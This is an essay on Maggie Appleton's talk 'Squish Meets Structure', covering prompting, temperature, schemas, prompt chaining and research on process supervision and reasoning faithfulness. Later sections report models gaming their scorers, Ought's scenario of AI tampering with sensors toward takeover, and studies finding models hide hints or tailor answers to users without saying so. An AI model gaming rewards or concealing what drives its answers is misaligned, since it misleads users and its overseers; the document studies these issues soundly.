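# Maggie Appleton's talk "Squish Meets Structure" on designing with language models

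## What is the talk, and what do "squish" and "structure" mean?

*Squish Meets Structure* (2023) is a conference talk by Maggie Appleton about designing software products with language models. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on an enormous body of text until it can plausibly continue almost any piece of writing. Appleton uses "squish" to mean the unpredictable, opaque and seemingly organic behaviour of these models. "Structure" means the predictability and inspectability of ordinary software, and the constraints that give a model more of those qualities. She advises choosing how much of each a product needs, and giving models small tasks whose inputs and outputs people can check.

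Appleton trained as a cultural anthropologist and worked for some years as an illustrator before moving into product design. In 2023 she was the sole designer of Elicit, a tool for literature reviews. The company had started as Ought, a research lab interested in AI safety, and took its product's name that year. In a literature review, somebody reads everything published on a question before running an experiment or setting a policy. On ShopTalk Show's *Language Models, AI, and Digital Gardens with Maggie Appleton*, a 2023 podcast interview, she gave the example of a government deciding whether to give every child iron supplements. Researchers usually open hundreds of PDFs and copy figures into a spreadsheet, which can take months. Elicit's users asked a question, the software found papers (or took the users' own), and language models extracted the data into a table. This work helps explain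 much of the talk's preference for structure, since a wrong number in a medical table can do real damage.

Appleton first gave the talk online on 20 June 2023, at a free event on AI. SmashingConf's *Schedule* (2023) lists it with the subtitle "Designing with Shoggoth", after a monster that became a mascot for language models. The published transcript is subtitled "Designing with Language Models". She then gave the talk in person in Freiburg in September 2023, at a two-day conference for which SmashingConf (2023) announced 260 attendees. Future Frontend's *Speakers* (2024) lists the same talk for 13 June 2024. Appleton later gave it in Antwerp, at a conference where Smashing Magazine's *Smashing Newsletter* (October 2024) reported 500 people.

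The audience was mostly web designers and developers, and they seem to have liked it. Smashing Magazine's *Smashing Newsletter* (March 2024) called the Freiburg version "brilliant", though the organisers were advertising the Antwerp version in the same paragraph. Jim Nielsen, in a note also titled *Squish Meets Structure*, quoted her remarks on training data and treated the mismatch between old interfaces and new technology as the main problem she identified.

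### Predicting the next word

Appleton uses the unfinished sentence "Rubber ducks are…" to explain how a language model generates text. The model assigns every possible continuation a probability based on patterns in its training text. "Yellow" and "small toys used in the bath" both get high probabilities. The software picks one continuation, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each step actually adds one token, which may be a whole word or part of one.

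Language models answer questions the same way. In written text an answer often follows a question, and Appleton thinks the internet text these models are trained on is accurate enough that the most likely continuation is right more often than not. This is a reasonable account of common questions, but it is much less reassuring for rare questions or ones that have no answer.

Appleton's example is the world record for crossing the English Channel entirely on foot. ChatGPT first said that a man called George had done it in 12 hours and 10 minutes. Asked again a few minutes later, it gave 6 hours and 57 minutes by Yannick, and after that 10 hours and 57 minutes by Chris. No such record exists. This is hallucination, in which a model presents something false or unsupported as fact. A question about a record is usually followed by a name and a time, so ChatGPT produced both without looking anything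 up.

Her slides also showed ChatGPT agreeing, under slight pressure, that one plus one is three, and Google's Bard chatbot denying that "mayonnaise" contains the letter n. On ShopTalk Show, Appleton said that the big models had since stopped agreeing to the wrong sum. She explained that developers tend to fix the examples that become famous, and she expected people to keep finding new failures.

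The same technology also did things that no earlier software could. Appleton cites GPT-4's exam results, around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and the SAT and the 99th on the GRE. She also shows how language models can measure how close two sentences are in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Compared with "Freiburg has excellent pretzels", "Freiburg makes baked goods" scores 0.711, "design is hard" scores 0.026 and "Angry plastic cowboys?" scores −0.034. A search engine can use these scores to find a relevant passage that shares few words with the query.

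Appleton calls the experience of meeting a model's abilities and failures at once "capability gaslighting", because a user cannot tell whether the model is a genius playing dumb or a dumb machine playing genius. She says only that using a model *feels* like gaslighting, not that anyone means to deceive the user. Success on one task tells a user little about how the model will do on the next. A model that passes the bar exam may still wrongly answer whether anyone has walked across the English Channel, a question we would trust a person who passed the exam to get right.

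### Grown, not built

Appleton compares language models to biology partly because nobody fully understands how a trained model arrives at its output, whereas engineers can explain how a car works. Training also looks a little like evolution, in that developers set a goal, score the model against it, and repeat until the scores improve. And models have skills that nobody planned, so people have to study them by experiment, as they would a new chemical compound or species. Appleton quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, who described neural networks (the mathematical structures underneath language models) as "a very complicated alien artefact".

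The Shoggoth is the popular version of this idea. The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft imagined Shoggoths as huge amoeba-like creatures of black slime with floating eyes. In the internet meme, the monster represents the model, and a friendly face on its front represents the model's polite behavior. Appleton reads the meme as a comment on training data. Most of GPT-3's training text came from two vast scrapes of the web, with about 15% from published books and 3% from Wikipedia. That was too much text for anyone to review. Later training added a polite chat interface on top.

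The metaphor is useful mainly because it changes how designers work. Someone who thinks of a model as a specimen will try it on many inputs before promising customers anything, and won't expect to trace a bad answer to a faulty line of code. Elicit worked this way. Appleton told ShopTalk Show that the company had a full-time evaluation team, with people grading answers by hand, and she was half inclined to say that evaluation and the resulting improvements make up 50% of the work in companies like hers.

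It misleads in other places. Engineers choose a model's architecture, its data and the goal of its training, whereas evolution has no designer and no target. A finished model is also a fixed collection of numbers. Given the same text, it computes the same scores for the next token, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Most of the variation users notice comes afterwards, when software picks at random among possible next tokens. So "squish" covers two different properties. A designer can turn the randomness down with a setting, but no setting makes the model's inner workings readable.

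The monster can also cause confusion. According to Appleton's podcast account, the meme began among people on Twitter who worry that future AI systems might secretly plot against humanity. In the talk, she uses it for something much more modest, a mass of unread text. Developers' failure to read the training data is documented, but the claim that a model has a hidden motive would need separate evidence. The image of a mask makes it easy to slide from the first claim to the second.

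### Why ordinary interfaces mislead

People use computers to run payrolls and traffic lights because computers follow instructions exactly, millions of times over. When a user presses a button in conventional software, a known series of functions runs. If the result is wrong, a programmer can eventually find out why. Users have learned to expect this, and designers generally consider an interface good when it behaves predictably.

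Language-model products use the same boxes and buttons as earlier software, but the process behind them is very different. Appleton's example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. People looking for ordinary web information got declarations of love, unsolicited sexual tangents, and threats. One reply became a catchphrase: "You have not been a good user. I have been a good Bing." Neither the chatbot's users nor its developers had expected this behavior.

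The episode is good evidence that a large company could release a model without knowing how it would behave, but weaker evidence that such behaviour is beyond control. In the podcast interview, Appleton said Microsoft had caused the problem by not telling the model clearly enough to avoid arguing with users or accusing them, and she described the later version as polite and accommodating. She concludes in the talk that designers may eventually need new interaction patterns for systems that are unpredictable by nature, but that for now they need to "put Shoggoth in a box".

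### The spectrum and the Goldilocks zone

Appleton places products on a line from squish to structure. A tool for exploratory poetry belongs towards the squishy end, and one that extracts data from scientific papers belongs towards the structured end. She does not explain why at length, but the reason seems to be that a poet can use many different lines, sees at once whether a suggestion is good, and loses nothing by discarding it. But the number of patients in a clinical trial has one correct value. Any other answer is an error, and someone reading the extracted data cannot detect it without checking the paper.

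Most products belong between the two ends of the line, in what Appleton calls the Goldilocks zone. At the far structured end, a language model does work that conventional programs already do faster and more cheaply, such as keyword search, and at the far squishy end it produces gibberish.

A single spectrum may not be enough. Amelia Wattenberger's *Bridging the hard and the soft* draws a similar contrast between rigid and flexible interfaces, but varies it along several dimensions, including how open-ended the task is and which layer of the software is involved. In her example of a finance app, a rigid system handles the transactions while a flexible, conversational layer gives budgeting advice. Appleton's spectrum can accommodate these differences if a designer places each part of a product on it separately. Elicit would then need some flexibility in interpreting a researcher's question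 and almost none in copying out a sample size.

### The levers

The easiest way to move along the spectrum is to change the prompt, the text that a designer or user gives the model. A bare request can be continued in many ways, but adding detail and a few sample inputs with the output wanted for each makes fewer continuations likely, because the model tends to continue a consistent pattern. On the podcast, Appleton gave the extreme case of a prompt full of examples of counting to ten, and said she could guarantee that the model would reply with nothing else. "Guarantee" is too strong, since examples make other replies less likely but don't rule them out. She also advised telling the model that it is clever and truthful, and said this produced substantially more correct answers, though the talk includes no measurements of the effect.

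Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effects carry over to every later request. Developers continue training a finished model on a small set of examples that pair an input with the ideal output, such as a clumsy essay with a polished version. Teams do this occasionally, as they would update code, and Appleton warned of diminishing returns once the model has picked up the pattern.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind of answers they rate highly. OpenAI relied heavily on this method for ChatGPT. Most of the politeness represented by the Shoggoth's smiley face comes from this training, and a company that builds on someone else's model inherits the result.

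Elicit's most important method was a different one, splitting a question into several small model calls.

### Temperature, worked through

Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of the next token. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a score, *z_i*. Software then turns the scores into probabilities with this formula, in which *T* is the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

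Suppose "Rubber ducks are" has only three possible continuations, with invented scores of 3 for "yellow" and 2 and 0 for the other two. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1. They add up to 28.5, so "yellow" has a probability of 20.1 / 28.5, or 71%. Each score is divided by the temperature before the exponential, so halving the temperature doubles every score.

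| Continuation | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | 88% | 71% | 55% |
| small | 2 | 12% | 26% | 33% |
| edible | 0 | 0.2% | 4% | 12% |

"Yellow" is about 400 times as likely as "edible" at the low setting, but only about four and a half times as likely at the high one. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top continuation approaches 100%, and at exactly 0 software picks the highest score every time. Appleton says answers become more original at around 0.7. Her figure is a rule of thumb, since the formula has no threshold there (these three scores would give roughly 80%, 19% and 1%).

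When Appleton set a model to T = 2 and asked for reading on architectural history, the reply began with words that seemed to be forming an answer but soon turned into strings of letters. T = 2 looks harmless in our example because there are only three candidates, while a real model has a much larger vocabulary. If we add 50,000 absurd tokens to the example, each with a score of −12, together they take about 1% of the probability at T = 1. At T = 2 each one is still unlikely, but there are so many that their combined share is about 94%, and "yellow" falls to 3%.

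Real scores change at every step. When one continuation scores far above the rest, it can remain the likely choice even at a high temperature, which would explain the sensible opening. But even if stray tokens had only a 20% chance at each step, the model would get through ten steps without one only about one time in nine. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model continues, so after the first few strays it is continuing nonsense, and sensible continuations no longer score so far above the rest.

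Low temperature makes output more repeatable, which people easily mistake for reliability. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If a false continuation has the highest score, it therefore stays on top at every temperature, and a setting of 0 will always select it. If someone had asked the Channel question at temperature 0, ChatGPT might well have named George all three times. The answer would still have been false, but the user wouldn't have seen the contradiction that revealed the error.

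### What designers can adjust in 2026

Prompts, examples and fine-tuning are still in use, but temperature has become a less dependable control because several developers have restricted it. In 2025 Anthropic told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top_p, a related control that limits the model's choice to the most likely tokens. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores both settings. A team that left "temperature 0" in its code for consistency would therefore get no error message to show that the setting had stopped working.

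OpenAI's models show a similar split. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a contributor found that reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer, generally allow no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning is switched off. Users can turn thinking on or off in Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but two settings that discourage repetition are fixed at zero.

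Many developers now let users set a model's effort, meaning how much it reasons before it replies. OpenAI's reference for programmers gives a scale that starts at "none" and "minimal" and rises through "low", "medium" and "high". Its guide to GPT-6 Astra explains how an application can raise the effort for a hard step mid-conversation and lower it again for routine follow-ups. Effort has no fixed place on Appleton's spectrum. Raising it makes the model do more computation, which may improve an answer without making its form more predictable. A designer who wants variety from a model with no temperature setting has to ask for it in the prompt, for example by requesting ten quite different opening lines.

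At the structured end, designers can use a schema, which is a stronger tool than any in the talk. A schema formally describes the output a program will accept: its fields, whether each holds text or a number, and which values are allowed. In OpenAI's programming reference, for example, developers describe a function's inputs in JSON Schema, a standard notation, so that a model can produce data that conventional software can use. The strict way to enforce a schema acts on the same formula as temperature. Before each draw, software removes every token that would break the rules, which is equivalent to giving it a score of minus infinity and so a probability of zero. This guarantees the form of the output, which Appleton's counting examples could not do. If the rules excluded "yellow" from the example above, "small" would rise to 88% at T = 1 and "edible" to 12%.

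A schema does not make the content correct. If it requires a whole number for the size of a clinical trial, the model will return one, whether or not it is right. If the paper never states the figure, this requirement can even cause the model to hallucinate one. Appleton told ShopTalk Show that her team had been quite successful in getting models to answer "I don't know". A schema for that table needs to allow a value meaning "not reported" so that the model can return it when the figure is missing.

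## Why does the talk break a question into small steps?

A schema can force a model to put a number in a table, but someone still has to check whether the number is right. Appleton proposes splitting the work into steps and checking those. Her example is the question "What are the side effects of magnesium supplements?"

GPT-4 gave Appleton a fairly complete list, plausible enough that she was tempted to accept it. But the list had no sources, so she couldn't tell whether an item came from medical research or somebody's blog. It also showed no steps between her question and the answer, so if an item was wrong, she couldn't find out why.

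### The magnesium chain

Her alternative is to work out how a careful human researcher would answer the question, then build software that follows the same steps.

| Step | What does the work | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Search Google Scholar | Ordinary search software | The query and the papers it returned |
| Compare each title and abstract with the question | Language model | Each paper's similarity score |
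| Sort by score and filter by number of citations | Ordinary code | The papers kept and dropped |
| Write sub-questions about dosage, age, gender and how common each effect is | Language model | The list of sub-questions |
| Answer them from the papers | Language model | Each answer and the text the model received |
| Condense the answers into a summary | Language model | The summary, set against the answers |

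This is prompt chaining, which the talk also calls compositionality. Appleton concedes that the final summary may not differ much from GPT-4's list, but the separate steps let someone trace a mistake. Suppose the summary omits a side effect that appears only at high doses. A developer can look for it in the answers about dosage, then in the papers that passed the filter, then in the search results. If the effect is in the search results but not in the papers that passed, the filter is at fault.

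The ordinary steps involve judgments too. A citation filter favours older papers, because new ones have had little time to collect citations, so it could hide a recently discovered side effect. But the rule is written in code, so a developer can read and change it.

Errors accumulate in a chain. If each of six steps is right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole chain is right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A chain helps only if the small steps are much more reliable than one big call, or if somebody catches the errors along the way. Each model call is still as opaque as GPT-4's original answer, though it handles a smaller piece of the question.

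### Tiny reasoning engines

Appleton's approach is to treat models as "tiny reasoning engines, rather than sources of truth". Someone who asks GPT-4 about magnesium is using it as a source of truth, because the facts have to come from its training. A model used as a tiny reasoning engine gets its facts from a text the designer trusts, such as a scientific paper, the user's own notes or Wikipedia. It performs one small operation on that text, such as summarising it, extracting data or finding contradictions between claims.

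In a talk on generative AI and the web that she first gave in April 2023, Appleton (2023) acknowledged that some of these operations still draw on general training data, though she thought hallucination was much less likely with a narrow task. She also described the outputs as interim material for a person's thinking, not suitable for publishing as is.

The steps in a chain don't have to follow a fixed order. Appleton also describes a loop in which the model observes the data it has, reflects on it, plans an action and carries it out, which she compares to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In the magnesium case, the model might find that all its papers concern high doses, search for low-dose trials, and then look again. This is more flexible, but the developer no longer knows in advance which steps will run. Appleton's remedy is to involve a person who can redirect the model when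 it goes off track.

Appleton put this more strongly in the earlier talk, where she warned that handing whole tasks to agents, which choose and carry out their own steps, was "the path to self-destruction" and what worried most AI safety researchers. She said systems with close human supervision would be slower and less convenient, but safer. *Squish Meets Structure* still includes the loop and the human but doesn't repeat the warning.

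### Ought's reasons

The April talk credited Ought with several years of research on prompt chaining. Others were working on it too, and *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) presented chained prompts as a way to make working with a model more transparent and controllable. Ought's purpose was more ambitious. In its plans for 2022, it wanted Elicit both to improve people's reasoning and to show that a powerful AI system could consist of steps that humans understand. About 1,500 people a month were using Elicit at the time.

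In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (April 2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued for process supervision, in which developers check the individual steps a system takes. In outcome-based training, developers adjust the whole system according to how good its final results look or score. People already trust some things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space.

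Their own example was someone wondering whether to take iron supplements. The person clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study is relevant, is a randomised trial (or an analysis of several), and has an acceptable risk of bias. The person discards any study that fails a test and, if none remain, relaxes the question and searches again. The magnesium chain clearly resembles this procedure, but it filters by citations rather than by study quality. That makes it easier to automate but medically weaker, since a badly designed trial can collect plenty of citations.

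Stuhlmüller and Byun had two reasons for preferring process. First, many important tasks have no outcome to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast about a vaccine's long-term effects, but people can judge the evidence and reasoning behind it now. Second, a system trained to score well may learn to exploit the scoring. A literature tool trained only on user ratings might come to write summaries that sound authoritative whether or not the studies support them. Stuhlmüller and Byun feared that much more capable systems would raise their scores by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions, which they thought could end in an AI takeover. A system has less opportunity to exploit its scoring if each component is small and people understand its job.

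A later critique, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, objects that readable steps are "a hope" and not a plan, because nothing forces the hidden computation between them to match what the model prints. The essay mainly addresses Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, which allows long stretches of hidden work. It describes systems with little hidden computation in each step, as Ought proposed, as less worrying but unlikely to do much that is useful. The disagreement is therefore about whether difficult intellectual work can be divided into small pieces. A literature review divides quite well because researchers already do it by procedure, but inventing a new theory may not.

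None of this appears in *Squish Meets Structure*. Appleton only asks her audience why they would trust a model's reasoning if they can't see it. Web designers don't need a theory of AI takeover to want sources for a medical claim. Her practical case gets weaker if single answers become accurate and come with good citations, while Ought's concern about gamed scores becomes more serious as models become more capable.

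### What Ought's experiments found

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on tasks from Elicit. Appleton was a co-author and made the figures. A developer starts with a simple chain, runs it on papers for which people have already written the correct answers, finds the step that caused each failure, improves that step, and repeats. To make this practical, Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, which records every call in a run and displays the calls as a tree. Clicking a call shows the exact prompt, the model's reply and the code that produced them. Ought designed the display to stay usable for runs with hundreds or thousands of model calls.

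In the first task, the software had to decide whether a clinical trial used a placebo. Elicit's existing method already had two steps. One model ranked the paper's paragraphs, and a second, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, answered from the top one. This method got 14 trials wrong, all of which had used a placebo. In every case, the first step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly. The developers then built two new methods. One imitated their own reasoning by identifying the groups in the trial and checking whether any looked like a placebo group. The other answered the question from each paragraph separately and combined the answers.

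Accuracy rose to 98%, and according to the ICE records, almost all of the improvement came from the second route. The other route, which looked more like how a person would work, repeatedly produced the answer that the matter was unclear. This result supports inspecting the steps, but it counts against Appleton's advice to copy how a thoughtful researcher works, at least when the goal is accuracy.

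| Task | Elicit's existing method | Best new chain | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| How well did participants adhere to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions from QASPER, a set about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The developers kept these test cases separate from the ones they used for improving the chains. For adherence, they found a neat way to select paragraphs. They gave text-davinci-002 a paragraph and a question, and measured how probable it found the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If that sentence has *t* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *p_t*, the score is:

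score = exp((1/t) Σ log p_i)

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would give √0.36, or 0.6, while 0.2 and 0.05 would give 0.1. A low score means the model assigns a low probability to the reply "not mentioned", so the paragraph probably contains the answer. The share of relevant paragraphs the software found rose from 9% to 76%, partly because the old method passed on only one paragraph per paper.

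That change raised adherence accuracy from 53% to 61%. Adding sample answers by experts to the prompt raised it to 70%, largely by showing the model how much numerical detail to include. Neither change made the chain longer. When Reppert and colleagues added a step that re-checked the selected paragraphs, or one that filled in missing context, accuracy fell from 61% to 54%. The chain helped here because developers could see which part to fix, but splitting the task into smaller steps did not reliably help.

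The samples were small. Correct placebo descriptions rose from 5 to 13 out of 20, and a 95% confidence interval for the new accuracy runs from about 41% to 85%. The 135 adherence answers came from a smaller number of papers, so they were not fully independent. A simple program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of trials correctly. The chain reached 98%, a difference of two trials. The program scored 10% on describing the placebo, where the wording varies more and the information may be scattered through the paper.

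The models also date from 2022. text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens, including both prompt and reply, which is too few for many full papers. Reppert and colleagues attributed most of their gains to better use of long texts. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so some of that advantage has probably gone. The people inspecting the steps were also developers who had the correct answers, which made their job easier than that of an Elicit user, who is still looking for the answer.

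### Did outcome-based training win?

Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead in early 2023 because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush it" on performance unless somebody built the infrastructure to make chains competitive. Stuhlmüller and Byun had based the same fear on history, since systems trained end to end had replaced the early structured systems in both image recognition and language processing. Tuning all the parts of a working chain together can usually raise its overall score, but the parts may then no longer do the jobs their names suggest. On the forum version of Ought's essay, a reader doubted companies would resist the pressure to do this, but suggested that reusable components might survive because they are cheaper.

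Mathematics soon gave outcome-based training a striking success. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero whose training rewarded correct final answers and a simple output format, with no reward for the quality of the reasoning. For each problem the model generated 16 attempts, and the training compared each attempt's reward *r_i* with the others:

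A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach that no developer had designed.

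DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps but gave it up. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the software that judged the steps. These problems are a setback for process supervision as a training method, but they matter less for Elicit's chains, where a developer defines the steps beforehand.

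The same paper contains some support for Ought. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in the next model, the reasoning became easier to read but performance dropped slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that its approach depends on reliable scoring, which is difficult for open-ended writing, and that the model learned to game the score during long training against a model of human preferences.

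Researchers have been applying outcome-based training to literature reviews, even though these are much closer to open-ended writing than to a maths competition. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) uses it to train agents that search scientific papers, with questions whose final answers software can check. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies it to long, cited reports, which have no single correct answer. Its agent decides when to search, what to read and when to write. Another model scores the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of a list of criteria, and the total is a weighted average of those scores. For example, a report on magnesium that fully met a criterion of weight 2 on common side effects and half met one of weight 1 on dosage would score (2 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83.

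The most relevant comparison is between DR Tulu, a trained agent, and Ai2 ScholarQA, a hand-built chain for scientific literature that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They practically tied on a benchmark of literature questions, where DR Tulu scored 88.3 and the chain 87.7. Across four benchmarks, including health and general research, DR Tulu averaged 65.6 and the chain 57.7. DR Tulu also cost about $0.002 per question, while the chain cost $1.30. This is an impressive result for outcome-based training because DR Tulu is a small model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it doesn't show what a good chain could do with a cheaper model.

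But the model was trained on more than outcomes. With the same search tools and no extra training, the underlying model scored 57.2 on the literature benchmark. Training it to imitate GPT-5's research sessions raised the score to 72.3, and training on graded reports raised it further. Shao and colleagues also had to deal with the gaming that Ought had predicted. A model could improve its citation score by copying retrieved text word for word, so their method uses a second model to look for such tricks during training and write new criteria that penalise them.

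Chains have a mixed record in studies of untrained systems. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) compared a single agent with a multi-agent workflow designed by a language model, using the same underlying model and computing budget for both. The single agent scored higher on questions about long documents, by 48% to 40.5%, and on financial documents, by 38% to 33%. Each of these tests had 200 questions, so the leads were 15 and 10 questions. On a version of the first test that was deliberately made harder, the workflow won by 51.6% to 12.3%. The paper's premise is that a workflow is worth having only where a single agent fails, so the harder test shows that such tasks exist but provides little evidence of how common they are.

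*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) separates the plan from the number of agents that carry it out. One agent playing all the roles in a single conversation matched or slightly beat several agents doing the same work, and cost less. Automatically designed workflows clearly beat those written by people. Reppert and colleagues had hoped for something like this, since they expected language models to eventually write and debug the chains themselves. But if developers choose automatic designs purely by their final scores, they bring back outcome-based selection, now applied to whole workflows, and may keep a step that helps the score even if its reasoning is unsound.

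The forecast has therefore come true for mathematics, and on cost it looks right for literature search as well. A hand-built chain is still easiest to justify when every item needs the same treatment. An agent like DR Tulu cites the passages it relied on, so a reader can check its claims, but it works out new steps for each question. Somebody filling a table from 200 clinical trials needs the software to look for the dosage in every paper, including those an agent might have stopped reading early.

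## Can users check an answer by looking at the steps?

Appleton asks, "If you can't see how it reasons, why would you trust its reasoning?" The question combines three things that a person might see. Someone using the magnesium chain can read each step's input and output. If the software keeps the passage behind each answer, they can also compare a claim with the paper it came from. But neither of these shows the model's actual reasoning. When a model reads a trial report and returns "diarrhoea at 400 mg", the user sees the report and the reply, but not the computation between them.

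Often this doesn't matter, because a person can check the dose against the report without knowing how the model found it. It matters more when no single passage settles the question, such as how to weigh two trials that disagree. The user may then have little besides the model's explanation to judge the answer by, so we need to know whether such explanations are true.

### Does the stated reasoning match what the model did?

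Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard for faithfulness. The written steps must affect the answer, and the conclusion must depend on them. The steps must also include every important cause and correctly describe how those causes worked together.

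Splitting a question into separate calls ought to help, since text left out of a call can't influence the model's answer to it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. In one condition, the model reasoned in the usual way. In another, it wrote and answered sub-questions in one continuous text. In the third, it answered each sub-question in a fresh context that left out the original question, then combined the answers.

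The researchers then cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on the part they had removed or changed. They also added biasing material to the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
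|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to an inserted mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning but lowered accuracy by about four points. The middle column shows that sub-questions alone made the effect of bias worse. Separate contexts seem to protect against bias by keeping the biasing text away from the model, which a chain's designer controls. The protection is incomplete, because most inserted mistakes still left the final answer unchanged, and the call that combines the answers can still fail to use some of them.

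Current reasoning models produce far longer explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently influenced it, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were also longer than the faithful ones, so users shouldn't take length as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

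Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low 2025 figures don't hold for every model. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of their final answers did, so a product that displays only the answer would hide many of the admissions. These rates depend heavily on who or what does the classifying. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a finding that changing the classifier alone can move a faithfulness score by up to 30 percentage points.

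The newest experiment is the most relevant to a literature tool, which gets much of its text from searches and uploaded files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They also supplied evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails or notes. When an answer followed the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning included a decision to do so.

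All 15 models recorded it less often when the evidence came from a tool. The important quantity for a user is how often an answer gets tailored with no record:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that say so)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those include a record of it, then 30% of all answers are tailored without a record. This rate of unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when evidence of the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's own messages. Telling the models to attribute every influence to its source narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring rose for the user's messages. Gema and colleagues tested personal preferences, not scientific evidence, so I would not apply the numbers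 to Elicit. But a model that reads a researcher's notes before summarising the trials could plausibly lean towards the researcher's view in the same way.

Even honest reasoning may be hard to use. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a mathematical solution mattered by restarting the model 50 times from that point. With *V* as the chance of reaching the same final answer before a step and *Q* as the chance after it, the step's importance is:

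A = Q − V

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible error that looked almost interchangeable. One had no effect, while the other exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of a correct answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, beat a simple baseline but scored well below the best result the data allowed. People might do better, but a reasoning model can write more than a thousand steps, and few users will read them.

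### Do sources and visible steps help people catch errors?

If the model's account of itself is unreliable, the case for chains must depend on the parts a person can check independently. Wu, Terry and Cai's *AI Chains* included an early test with 20 people, who produced better results with chained prompts than without them and rated the system as more transparent and easier to control. That supports chains as a way of working, but people can feel that a system is transparent without noticing when it is wrong.

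A citation that nobody opens raises confidence in an answer without offering any protection. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among people who checked them, though some of those people may have chosen to check because they were already suspicious. Checking matters because chatbots' citations sometimes misrepresent a source or name one that doesn't exist (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026).

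The best recent evidence for Appleton's side comes from chatbots that analyse data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes links from each claim to the analysis behind it, with the steps and results shown in a floating window. In crowdsourced experiments, people rated wrong claims as less accurate when they had these links than when they had program code or no explanation. They tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with the links than with no explanation. The links therefore improved people's judgement of both wrong and correct claims, which random citations can't do. The paper suggests that the steps worked better than code because they were more accessible. However, the experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, and a user filling in a table also has to find the right value.

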